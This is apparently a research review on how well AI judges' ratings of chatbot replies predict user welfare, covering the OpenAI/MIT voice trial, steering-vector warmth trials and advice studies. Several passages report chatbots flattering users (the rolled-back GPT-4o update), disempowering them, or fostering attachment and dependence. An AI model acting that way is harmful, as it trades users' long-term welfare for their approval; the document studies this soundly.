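In most of these studies, the experts and the judge read the same text and knew nothing else about the user. If the text leaves out something important, they can agree and both be wrong. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, measured how much a judge's verdict depends on this missing information. They put common health and money questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked professionals in those fields to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile in its prompt.

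In one example from the study, a user asks a chatbot about getting in shape for a big event. The chatbot recommends smaller portions, a moderate calorie deficit and no fewer than 1,200 calories a day. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner with supportive friends, but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Overall, replies that scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For users with low vulnerability, scores stayed level or rose slightly.

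Users might close this gap by saying more about themselves. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding up to five facts to each question. They chose either the facts professionals thought most relevant or those ordinary users said they would be likely to mention, and the two lists were nearly the same. With five facts in the question, the replies improved and the score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge without the profile.

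An AI judge gave all of these scores, and no expert checked them. A judge that reads a profile full of debts and illnesses may lower its score more than a doctor would, so the two-point drop is a rough estimate. The direction of the change is easier to believe, and it means that a score based on text alone describes how a reply would suit a fairly typical person. Such a score is likely to be most wrong about the people a welfare rubric is meant to protect. Comparing the judge with clinicians who read the same text would not reveal this error.

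### Predicting what users like

Users know their own circumstances, so their reactions contain information that experts lack. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges can predict those reactions. It used 2,000 replies from a popular Chinese AI assistant, half of which had received positive feedback from users and half negative. All the users had agreed to share their logs. Each of 26 models read the conversations and predicted whether the user's feedback was positive or negative, so guessing would be right half the time.

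| Judge | Liked replies identified | Disliked replies identified | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1% | 61.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 65.1% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 49.3% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.7% | 11.6% | 55.6% |
| Judge trained on user feedback | 82.1% | 72.4% | 77.2% |

All 26 models leaned towards predicting that the user was happy, and DeepSeek V3 predicted this almost every time. Three of the stronger models did worse when Hong and colleagues had them score replies on established multi-part rubrics, identifying only 20 to 42% of the disliked replies. Five models were on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate when asked to work out what sort of person the user was before predicting the reaction. This fits Kempermann and colleagues' finding that the verdict depends on the reader as well as the reply.

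The last row of the table shows a judge that Hong and colleagues trained on about 17,000 reactions from other conversations. It beat every general-purpose model, so a judge can learn what users like. But this result is weak evidence about welfare. The most common fault in the disliked replies was excessive length, which has little to do with users' long-term interests. Very few users leave reactions, and Hong and colleagues found only 65 explicit dislikes in a sample of 40,000 sessions. A judge trained to predict approval also relies on the signal that welfare judges were supposed to improve on.

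In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) asked 94 people to imagine themselves in everyday situations involving private information, such as answering an email with someone's medical details in the thread. Each person read five of GPT-5's replies and rated how helpful they were and how well they protected privacy. At least five people rated each of the 90 replies, and their agreement was weak (alpha = 0.36). For one reply in five, at least two people gave answers at opposite ends of the scale when asked whether they would use it.

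Five AI judges answered the same questions and agreed with one another at 0.78, but their scores correlated with the participants' average ratings at between 0.24 and 0.68. A developer who ran only the judges might take their agreement as a sign of accuracy, when the models may just have learned similar habits from similar data. The participants also disagreed with one another, and many of them were applying different standards of privacy. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), which compared 13 models with 677 people, likewise reports that capturing a general notion of privacy is very different from representing individuals' opinions.

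The same problem arises in other parts of welfare besides privacy. Advice to call a friend, for example, suits some lonely users but not others, so a single score for that reply is at best an average across them.

### Replies that users like and judges mark down

Users can also like responses that harm them or dislike ones that help them, and a judge that agreed with them in those cases would be a bad judge of their welfare. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model more sycophantic and which OpenAI rolled back within days. OpenAI later reported that the update had done well in automated evaluations and that users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and gave more weight to the positive results.

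Both kinds of check in this section therefore failed to stop the release. The automated evaluations missed the problem because none of them tested for it, which a better rubric could fix. The trials with users had a more basic flaw, because they measured immediate reactions and flattery is pleasant to receive. Asking more users on the same day would only have measured that enjoyment more precisely.

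*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and academic partners, later found a similar pattern in ordinary use. The researchers used AI classifiers to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for replies that could leave users with less control over their own lives, which they call disempowerment. A chatbot might confirm a user's false belief, tell them what to value, or script a message to a partner that they send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users gave a thumbs-up more often in conversations that the classifiers flagged as potentially disempowering than in conversations generally.

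That result alone could mean either that the classifiers recognized harm users could not yet see, or that they were too quick to label welcome help as harmful. The study offers some evidence on which explanation is right, from conversations in which users later showed signs of having acted on what Claude told them, such as regretting a message they had sent. When Claude had made value judgments or decisions for these users, approval was lower than usual, which supports the first explanation. Approval stayed high when users had come to hold false beliefs, but that would be expected even if the beliefs were harmful, since people who still believe something false have no reason to complain about it.

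These signs come from what users mentioned in a chat, so they fall far short of measured outcomes, and a user who regrets one message may be glad of the advice a month later. They do show that users' answers depend on when they are asked. A randomized trial by Kirk and co-authors also supports this, since the appeal of companion-like chatbots faded over weeks of use.

### What agreement can establish

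High agreement with experts shows that a judge applies a rubric much as they would, which helps in interpreting outcome studies. Suppose a developer's month-long trial finds that the judge's scores don't predict loneliness. Without a comparison with experts, the developer couldn't tell whether the rubric was wrong or the judge had misread it. High agreement would make the rubric the more likely problem. Agreement is also nearly enough to validate a judge on criteria about the text itself, such as whether a reply to a suicidal user included a working crisis line.

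A judge's agreement with its raters cannot show that following the rubric makes people's lives better. The rubrics for suicide risk and psychosis both contain rules that are assumed to help users. Reese and colleagues mark a reply down for giving any practical advice other than a referral, because nobody has shown that chatbots can advise people with psychosis safely. Bentley and colleagues, by contrast, count evidence-based coping strategies as good practice for users at risk of suicide. Reese and colleagues also mark a reply down for challenging a delusion, although they cite guidelines that encourage therapists to help patients re-evaluate their beliefs. These rules may be justified, since the two conditions differ and a chatbot is not a therapist. But if one of the rules turned out to harm users, the judge would still agree with its raters as well as before.

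A little arithmetic shows how weak the inference from agreement to outcomes can be. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with experts' ratings at 0.8, better than the median in Li and colleagues' review, and the experts' ratings correlate with users' later well-being at 0.2. The correlation r between the judge's scores and well-being must then lie within these limits:

r = 0.8 × 0.2 ± √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.2²)) = 0.16 ± 0.59

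If a judge's ratings correlate with experts' ratings at 0.8, and the experts' ratings correlate with users' well-being at 0.2, the judge's correlation with well-being could be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.75. If the judge's departures from the experts are pure noise, it will be 0.16, slightly lower than the experts' correlation. If the judge departs from them by rewarding flattery, it could be negative. For a correlation of 0.8 with experts to guarantee even a positive link with well-being, the experts' ratings would have to correlate with well-being at more than 0.6. That seems unlikely, because in psychotherapy, for instance, expert ratings of therapists' skill have been only weakly linked to how patients fare.

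The same limits mean that low agreement does not prove a judge useless. A judge could disagree with the experts because it has picked up something they overlook, and it could predict well-being better than they do. An agreement study could not reveal this, because it counts every disagreement with the experts as an error. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know whether VERA-MH results carry over to real conversations and user outcomes, and MIT Media Lab calls linking ImpactBench scores to real outcomes an essential next step. In ImpactBench's emotional conversations, for example, the chatbots avoided inviting the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. Experts and judges can readily agree that a reply ends with such an invitation, but researchers would have to study the users to learn whether these invitations make people more dependent on the chatbot or just make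 them feel listened to.

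## Machine ratings and later outcomes in the OpenAI and MIT studies

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published joint research that combined people's conversations with ChatGPT, machine ratings of those conversations, and questionnaires that the same people filled in weeks later. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use and further results from the trial.

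According to MIT Media Lab, the trial's purpose was to find out how a chatbot's features, such as its personality, and the ways people use it affect their loneliness, social life and dependence on it. The team did not set out to test AI judges, but the trial is close enough to such a test that its results are relevant to them.

### A month with an assigned chatbot

The team recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, a service that finds participants for online studies. Each person got a ChatGPT account for 28 days, had to use it for at least five minutes a day, and earned $100 for finishing. The team randomly assigned people to one of three modes:

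- **Text:** ordinary typed chat, with the voice feature switched off.
- **Neutral voice:** spoken chat, with a system prompt that made ChatGPT more distant and professional than usual.
- **Engaging voice:** spoken chat, with a system prompt that made it more engaging than usual.

The team also randomized what people talked about. One third got a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory. Another third got a practical one, such as a question about how to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. Combining the three conversation types with the three modes made nine conditions.

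The outcomes were loneliness (UCLA-8), social ties (Lubben-6), emotional dependence and problematic use. Participants answered the first two questionnaires before they started, but first answered the other two at the end of week one, presumably because people can hardly report dependence on a chatbot they haven't used yet. Any dependence that developed in the first week counts as part of the starting level, so the trial could miss an effect that appeared quickly.

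Only 981 people, or 39%, finished. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they may not stay alike if different kinds of people leave each one. For example, if the engaging voice drove away people who found it intrusive, that mode would look better than it was. The nine conditions ended with an average of 109 people and at least 99 each, so none seems to have lost far more people than the others, though the kinds of people who left could still have differed. Finishing also required keeping up a daily task for a month, which probably excluded many people whose lives were going badly.

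People in the voice conditions could still type, so the contrast between voice and text was weaker than one would expect from the design. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and some may have gone back to typing because they were used to it.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but socializing less, and either change might have happened without the chatbot. People often join a study when they feel worse than usual and later return towards normal, and a holiday or bad weather during the month could also have affected the results. Phang and colleagues list the missing group among the things they would change. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a later experiment, suggests that such a group matters, because it found that people who had given up AI for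 a period were less lonely than a control group two weeks after the period ended.

### How the classifiers label a conversation

The project's machine ratings come mainly from the EmoClassifiers, a set of 25 questions that a language model answers about a conversation. Five are about whether the conversation as a whole suggests loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 are about specific cues. Twelve cover the user's messages (seeking support, for instance), six cover the chatbot's messages (using a pet name like "sweetie", for instance), and two cover a message together with its reply.

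Suppose the user who wrote at 1 a.m. about a breakup had been in the trial. The software would first ask the model whether the whole conversation suggests loneliness. If the model answered yes, the software would ask about each narrower cue associated with loneliness, once for every relevant message, with the earlier messages included as context. The model can answer yes, no or unsure. A conversation counts as containing pet names, for example, if one appears anywhere in it, and the user's rate is the share of their conversations that contain them. If none of the relevant broad questions gets a yes, the software skips the narrower ones and records a no. This saves a lot of computing, since OpenAI ran the classifiers on more than three million conversations, most of which had little emotional content.

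Flagging a whole conversation because of one message makes long conversations look more emotional than they are. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of relevant messages, it will wrongly flag about 5% of conversations with five such messages and 39% of those with 50 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and adjust for it in a separate analysis, while Fang and colleagues count by message instead. OpenAI checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples, and Phang and colleagues recommend using the results to describe broad patterns rather than to give a precise account of any one exchange.

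Most EmoClassifiers detect features of a conversation, such as a pet name, that are neither good nor bad for the user in themselves, so they don't give welfare verdicts. Fang and colleagues added a set that comes closer. It labels the chatbot's prosocial behavior, or how supportively and considerately it treats the user, including whether it responded with empathy and whether it ignored the user's boundaries. Many welfare rubrics contain similar items.

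### Better ratings without better outcomes

Text chat did best on these ratings. The classifiers detected empathetic replies 47% of the time in text, compared with 43% and 29% in the two voice modes. They detected the chatbot ignoring boundaries 3% of the time in text and 14% of the time with the engaging voice. The EmoClassifiers also detected more emotional cues in the chatbot's text messages than in its messages in either voice mode. A developer choosing among the three on empathy and respect for boundaries would have released the text version.

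In the March 2025 analysis of the outcomes, people who used either voice ended the month less lonely, less emotionally dependent and with less problematic use than people who used text for the same amount of time. The differences were small and did not hold at every level of use. People who used the neutral voice for longer socialized less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

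The ratings barely account for some differences between text and voice, so this result doesn't necessarily show that they favored the wrong mode. The classifiers score only words, so a kind tone of voice doesn't raise the score, although tone is much of what voice adds. People also tend to type several questions at once and get one long answer, while in speech they ask one thing at a time. A long answer has more room for a sympathetic sentence, so the text chatbot may have scored well on empathy partly because its replies were longer.

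Comparing the two voice modes avoids most of these problems, because only the system prompt differed. The ratings differed clearly between the modes, with rates of empathetic replies 14 percentage points apart and more emotional cues in the engaging version's messages. But Phang and colleagues found no clear sign that users expressed more emotion to the engaging voice than to the neutral one. If a friendlier chatbot barely changes how people talk to it, it is unlikely to greatly change their lives outside the chat.

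Personal conversations triggered the classifiers more often, as expected given that the prompts asked about treasured memories. In the March analysis, again at equal usage, people assigned to personal conversations ended up lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also less dependent and with less problematic use. Whether the personal conversations were good for users therefore depends on how one weighs loneliness against dependence.

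### Why the advantage for voice disappeared

In a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of any condition, even though the chatbots' and users' behavior differed between conditions. They no longer report an advantage for voice or mixed effects of personal conversations. The participants and their answers were the same, so a change in the analysis probably explains the difference.

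The March result came from comparing people who spent equal time with their chatbots. But people chose how long to chat after they had met their chatbot, and the chatbot affected the choice. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. Adjusting for usage time when the treatment has changed it can create a difference where none exists.

Suppose half of the participants in each group have a bad month, for reasons that no questionnaire on the first day could have picked up. Their loneliness score is 3.0 at the end of the month, and everyone else's is 2.0. The chatbot doesn't affect anyone's loneliness. In the text group, only the people having a bad month chat a lot. In the voice group, half of the others chat a lot too, because voice is more fun.

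| | Text: share of group | Text: loneliness | Voice: share of group | Voice: loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50% | 3.00 | 75% | 2.67 |
| Light users | 50% | 2.00 | 25% | 2.00 |
| Everyone | 100% | 2.50 | 100% | 2.50 |

The bottom row correctly shows that voice and text are equally good. Yet among heavy users, those with voice are 0.33 less lonely, and an analysis that held usage constant would wrongly attribute the difference to voice. The difference arises because the heavy voice users include more people who were fine to begin with. Holding usage constant introduces this confounding, and a larger sample would not remove it.

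Adjusting for usage can also hide a real effect, such as the harm from extra chatting time in the earlier example of a chatbot that people used for an hour a day. If a company releases the engaging voice, people will also chat for longer, so the company needs to compare outcomes for everyone assigned to each mode, without adjusting for usage.

The March analysis also appears to have counted every person five times in its usage-adjusted results. The table of those results gives 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of rows of data minus the number of quantities the model estimates. The trial had 981 people, each with one final score to predict. Five rows per person would make 4,905, and subtracting nine estimated quantities gives exactly 4,896. Counting people five times would make the standard errors too small by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. A difference that looked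 like three standard errors, usually considered strong evidence, might really be 1.3, which chance produces quite often.

Another model in the March paper, which tracked people's answers from week to week, showed no effect of mode, a hint that the reported effect was fragile. The revised result agrees with that model and is safer to rely on.

### Heavy use and worse outcomes

In the revised analysis, people who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Among the heaviest tenth of users, about 98 people, socializing fell over the month while emotional dependence and problematic use rose. In the March analysis, heavier users were also lonelier at the end of the study.

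The link is weak for most people. The correlation between usage time and the change in socializing was −0.217, so usage accounted for about 5% of the variation (0.217² = 0.047). Usage also varied little. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues point out in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a critique of the March paper, that participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day when the study required five, and that even the heaviest users averaged less than 28. The pattern comes largely from the small group who went well beyond the required time.

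Ophir and colleagues argue that the link may run the other way, with lonely people turning to the chatbot. Some of that did happen. People with fewer social ties at the start used the chatbot slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. But differences at the start are too small to explain why heavy users' social lives got worse. From the correlations in Phang and colleagues' paper, one can work out the link between usage and change in socializing among people with equal ties at the start. The correlation between starting ties and later change was −0.069, so the adjusted figure is

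(−0.217 − (−0.09 × −0.069)) / √((1 − 0.09²) × (1 − 0.069²)) = −0.22

which is practically the same as before.

Their other proposal was that the team should have analyzed each person's change over the month instead of the final score. They imagine a participant, Jonny, who starts with the highest possible loneliness score of 32 and improves to 22. Since 22 is still high, they argue, the analysis would associate his heavy use with being lonely. But the analysis included starting scores, which deals with this. In simplified form, it was

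final = a + b × start + d × minutes

and subtracting the starting score from both sides gives

final − start = a + (b − 1) × start + d × minutes

so the estimate for minutes, d, is identical whether the analysis predicts the final score or the change. The estimate of b for loneliness was 0.877. If the average participant scored 16 throughout, the model would expect someone who started at 32 to end at about 30. Jonny's 22 is eight points better than that, and his heavy use would count in the chatbot's favor.

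Ophir and colleagues are right that people chose their own usage, and adjusting for starting scores can't account for what happens later. Someone who loses a job in week two may see fewer colleagues and talk to ChatGPT more. The link between usage and problematic use is also partly built into the questionnaire, which asks about signs of excessive use that heavy users are more likely to have. Metz (2025), in the Bloomberg news story *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, reports Fang as saying that the researchers were also wary of people concluding that more use is necessarily harmful.

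Ophir and colleagues are less careful about good news in their critique. They argue that the main finding should be that participants became less lonely, especially with the engaging voice. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the drop, and the revised paper no longer reports an advantage for the engaging voice. They also consider five minutes a day too little to make anyone much lonelier. If so, it is probably too little to help much either, and a trial of such light use would be a poor test of whether well-rated replies benefit users. They do accept that a lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

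### What ordinary users told OpenAI

Trial participants talk to a chatbot because a study pays them to, often about a topic they did not pick. To observe more natural use, OpenAI studied people who were already using ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in late 2024. It compared a random sample of them with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest senders of voice messages on at least one day. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. The software recorded only the classifiers' labels and linked them to each user's account number.

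The power users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and triggered some more than twice as often. Even among power users, emotional conversations were concentrated in a few people. Most of the roughly 6,000 whom OpenAI analyzed in detail rarely or never triggered a given classifier, while a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Over the following weeks, rates stayed level or fell for most people and rose for a minority. OpenAI knew too little about that minority's lives to tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as a breakup, had caused the rise.

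In November 2024 OpenAI also offered both groups an 11-question survey and received 4,076 responses. Phang and colleagues could match survey answers to classifier rates for about 400 users, after leaving out people who mostly chatted in languages other than English. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. They also more often expressed affection, described the chatbot as if it were human and sought support from it. Classifier rates were also related to some other answers, such as being upset by changes in the model.

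The survey gives only limited support for Phang and colleagues' interpretation that emotional cues in conversations can be useful signals of well-being. Someone who considers ChatGPT a friend may be lonely or content. People also express this attitude while chatting. If a user tells ChatGPT that it is their best friend and then says so again in the survey, the classifier has recognized something the user said, which is much like the agreement that earlier studies measured.

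Timing is another limit, because OpenAI collected the survey answers and the conversations during the same period. A classifier that matches how people feel now might still fail to predict how they will feel in a month. The 400 respondents were also an unusual group, because they had to use voice mode, which was at first available only on phones, and then happen to see the survey on the ChatGPT website and choose to answer it.

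### Using the trial to test judges

The most direct use of these data would be a simple regression of each person's change in loneliness on their classifier rates, to check whether people whose conversations got better ratings also fared better by the end of the trial. Fang and colleagues' March paper has no such analysis, even in its appendices. In their main text, Phang and colleagues break the rates down by condition, usage and loneliness at the start, but do not relate them to how people changed. They leave open whether measures taken from individual conversations can be correlated with the longer-term impact on users.

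That regression would need care because, in the breakdown by starting loneliness, people who were lonelier when they joined triggered the classifiers more often. Suppose starting loneliness had a correlation of 0.3 with the rate at which people triggered one classifier. Starting loneliness also predicts final loneliness very well. If the 0.877 in the March analysis is roughly the correlation between starting and final loneliness, the classifier's rate would correlate with final loneliness at about 0.3 × 0.877 = 0.26, even if nothing the chatbot wrote had any effect. A company that trained its chatbot to lower the rate might only teach it to steer people away from talking about being lonely.

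The random assignment avoids this problem because the people in the three modes were similar at the start. The ratings differed a good deal between modes, but the outcomes did not differ detectably. How much this counts against the ratings depends on how small an effect the trial could have detected. Each mode had about 327 people. If their first and last loneliness scores correlated at 0.877, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.1 SD between two modes. Without adjusting for starting scores, it would have had the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 SD. So the trial would probably have detected a moderate average effect on loneliness. It could easily have missed an effect of 0.05 SD, which might still matter because ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users at the time.

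A developer might therefore conclude that raising the share of empathetic replies from 29% to 47% does little for the loneliness of someone who chats for five minutes a day. It would be rash to extend that conclusion to people who chat for hours. It would also be rash to extend it to a chatbot that treats its users badly, because all three modes were versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI was willing to give to volunteers. Averages can also hide effects on particular people. In the March analysis, participants who began with high dependence and problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text, though that finding came from the same usage-adjusted models as the findings that did not last.

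The trial cannot show whether chatbots with higher ratings generally leave people better off, because its three modes give only three data points. With three random points, the R² between ratings and outcomes would exceed 0.8 about 30% of the time. Even if ratings and outcomes had lined up perfectly, with the best-rated mode producing the least lonely users, that would have been weak evidence. Comparing all nine conditions does not help much, since six of the differences among them come from the topics people were told to discuss, and a developer cannot choose what its customers discuss.

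An AI judge is worth using only if it improves on a forecast based on minutes of use and participants' starting scores. Minutes of use are easy to record, require no rubric, and were related to every outcome in the trial. Phang and colleagues found that total usage time predicted emotional engagement with the chatbot better than any other factor they examined. Heavy users also triggered the classifiers more often, so a rating could appear to predict dependence merely because it rises with time spent chatting.

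## Other randomized trials of chatbots and well-being

The three modes in the OpenAI and MIT trial differed in several ways at once. A trial that varies a single trait in measured steps can be compared more directly with an AI judge's scores, because a rubric can cover the same trait. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied relationship-seeking behavior this way in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and life experience, confides in the user and takes a personal interest in them. Such behavior often loses points on welfare rubrics for encouraging dependence.

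### Warmth in measured doses

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity as it processes text. They trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, and applied it to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download. A multiplier, λ, sets the vector's strength. The chatbot is very warm at λ = 1, behaves as usual at 0, and is cold and formal at −1.

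The trial steered the model because users can get a chatbot to abandon instructions in a prompt, though prompting would have been simpler. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A participant's chatbot therefore probably behaved much the same in the fourth week as in the first.

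The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, and randomly assigned them to one of five doses from −1 to 1. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned half to discuss personal and emotional matters and half to debate UK policy, and gave half a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. About 90% finished, compared with 39% in the OpenAI and MIT trial, and dropout was similar across doses. In a second study, another 1,506 people had one session with the chatbot and answered the questionnaires again about a month later.

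### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out or continue). The two usually rise and fall together, but a heavy gambler may still badly want to go to the casino long after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over, which they call separation distress.

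People found the warm chatbots (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the month, ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Developers usually train on preferences from single interactions, which here would have overstated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. People did not find the warm chatbots more helpful at any stage.

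Wanting moved in the opposite direction. Over the month, people with warm chatbots reported 6 points more separation distress than people with cold ones, and the gap widened. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness when conversations end can be a good sign, as it is when a friend goes home after a visit. Kirk and colleagues are less optimistic because the sense of being understood, which usually grows as a friendship deepens, declined week by week, and faster with the warm chatbots. Still, people with warm chatbots felt better understood on average, and the rise in distress came mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access.

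The team also measured attachment without a questionnaire. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once. But on average, the goodbye rate did not differ between warm and cold chatbots, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. This measure therefore provides weaker evidence than the questionnaires do that warmth creates attachment.

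For 23% of participants, wanting rose over the month while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person follows this pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 given a warm chatbot and emotional topics instead of a cold chatbot and policy debates. These numbers are rough because the method counts only the direction of each person's trend, not its size.

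None of this carried over to well-being. Before and after the month, participants answered the WHO-5, the UCLA-8, the Lubben-6 and a four-item screen for depression and anxiety, which the team combined into scores for emotional health and social health. The difference between warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, but that benefit also shrank over the month.

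The conversation topic mattered a little more than the chatbot's warmth. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 SD lower among people who discussed personal and emotional matters than among people who debated policy. Relative to people who had only one session, the first group's emotional health hardly changed while the policy debaters' improved, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm. This comparison is less reliable because the team did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Even so, a rubric that rewards a chatbot for exploring the user's feelings would favor the kind of conversation that did slightly less for emotional health in this trial.

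### Setting the judge's scores against the results

Kirk and colleagues also used AI judges to score relationship-seeking. GPT-4.1 rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on their replies to 100 test prompts, using a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by almost one point a year, and the median model from 2025 matched the steered chatbot at λ = 0.28. In a separate check, GPT-4o's scores for the steered chatbot rose by 2.39 points with each full step of λ. The judges' scores agreed with those of 297 volunteers, whose ratings of relationship-seeking in conversations also rose steadily with λ.

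The warm versions had an average λ of 0.75 and the cold ones −0.75, so a judge's scores for them would differ by about 3.6 points (1.5 × 2.39). Separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions, while emotional health differed by at most 0.05 SD in either direction, or 0.014 SD per point of judge score. A developer whose judge gives relationship-seeking lower scores therefore has good evidence that the behavior makes people more attached to the chatbot, but no evidence here that it makes them lonelier or more depressed within four weeks.

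The scores come from test prompts rather than the participants' own conversations, so they can be used to compare doses but not two people who had the same dose.

The judge would also have misranked the chatbots at the top of the range. Attachment and appeal both peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at 1, where people seem to have found the warmth overdone. The judge's scores for relationship-seeking keep rising with λ, so a judge that penalizes it would rate the version at 0.5 above the one at 1, even though people became more attached to it. If a developer started with a very warm chatbot and trained it to reduce the penalty, attachment would rise before it fell. The typical 2025 model is below the peak, so attachment should fall if it is made colder and rise if it is made a little warmer.

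### Advice that people followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used AI judges to score the participants' own conversations. In July 2025, 2,302 UK adults each had one 20-minute chat with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Their chatbots differed in their safety instructions, in how concrete their advice was meant to be, and in whether they had personal details about the user. A ninth group chatted about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

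Of those who had discussed a problem, 76% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. At follow-up, the two groups had almost the same well-being on a score that combined ten questionnaires (difference −0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). Straight after the chat, people who had discussed a problem had been slightly worse off (−0.09), perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about it.

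People who followed GPT-4o's advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the difference was at least as large in the hobby group (0.17 compared with 0.11), so it doesn't show that the advice was good. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better a few weeks later, whatever the suggestion is.

The judges scored how much advice each conversation contained, how serious the problem was, how hard the advice would be to reverse, and how sycophantic the chatbot was. Overall sycophancy had no clear link with whether people followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues did find a link for two parts of sycophancy, flattery and seeking the user's approval. Their main results on well-being compare the trial's groups, and people who followed advice with people who did not. They do not compare conversations that the judges scored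 high with those scored low. The trial's data, which include scored transcripts and later questionnaires from about 2,190 people, would allow that comparison. But each person had only one conversation, so any link between scores and well-being would probably be weak.

Another judge checked every reply for harmful advice before the participant saw it. The team trained it on replies that clinicians, career coaches and counselors had rated, and it told safe replies from harmful ones 96% of the time. This figure applies to fairly clear cases, because the team first removed replies on which the professionals' ratings differed widely. The professionals' agreement with one another was poor (kappa between 0.11 and 0.35). Researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09% of all replies in the study to be potentially harmful.

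The software withheld every reply the judge flagged and generated another. This was the right way to protect participants, but it means the trial cannot show how the flagged replies would have affected them.

### What the chatbot knows about the user

Neither the safety instructions nor the instructions to be concrete affected well-being at follow-up. People whose chatbot had their questionnaire answers and background scored slightly higher than people whose chatbot did not (by 0.05, interval 0.01 to 0.08), but no higher than the hobby group. This fits with Kempermann and colleagues' finding that a judge rates the same reply differently once it has a profile of the user. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, however, giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations did not affect emotional or social health.

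In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. The chatbot had a summary of their previous chats, a profile based on a long survey, or no personal information. The study measured how people related to the chatbot and to advice, not their loneliness or mood. The three groups did not differ in how close they felt to the chatbot, how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted in a test of overreliance, or how much they regretted sharing information. Closeness rose over the five days in all three groups.

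People who had no personalization, or only the memory, became less comfortable asking other people for advice over the course of the study. People with the survey-based chatbot did not show this drop, and their advantage over the unpersonalized group was clearest for asking experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of survey answers seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a replacement for a person. This explanation is a guess, and without a group that didn't use a chatbot, the study can't show whether the chats caused the drop.

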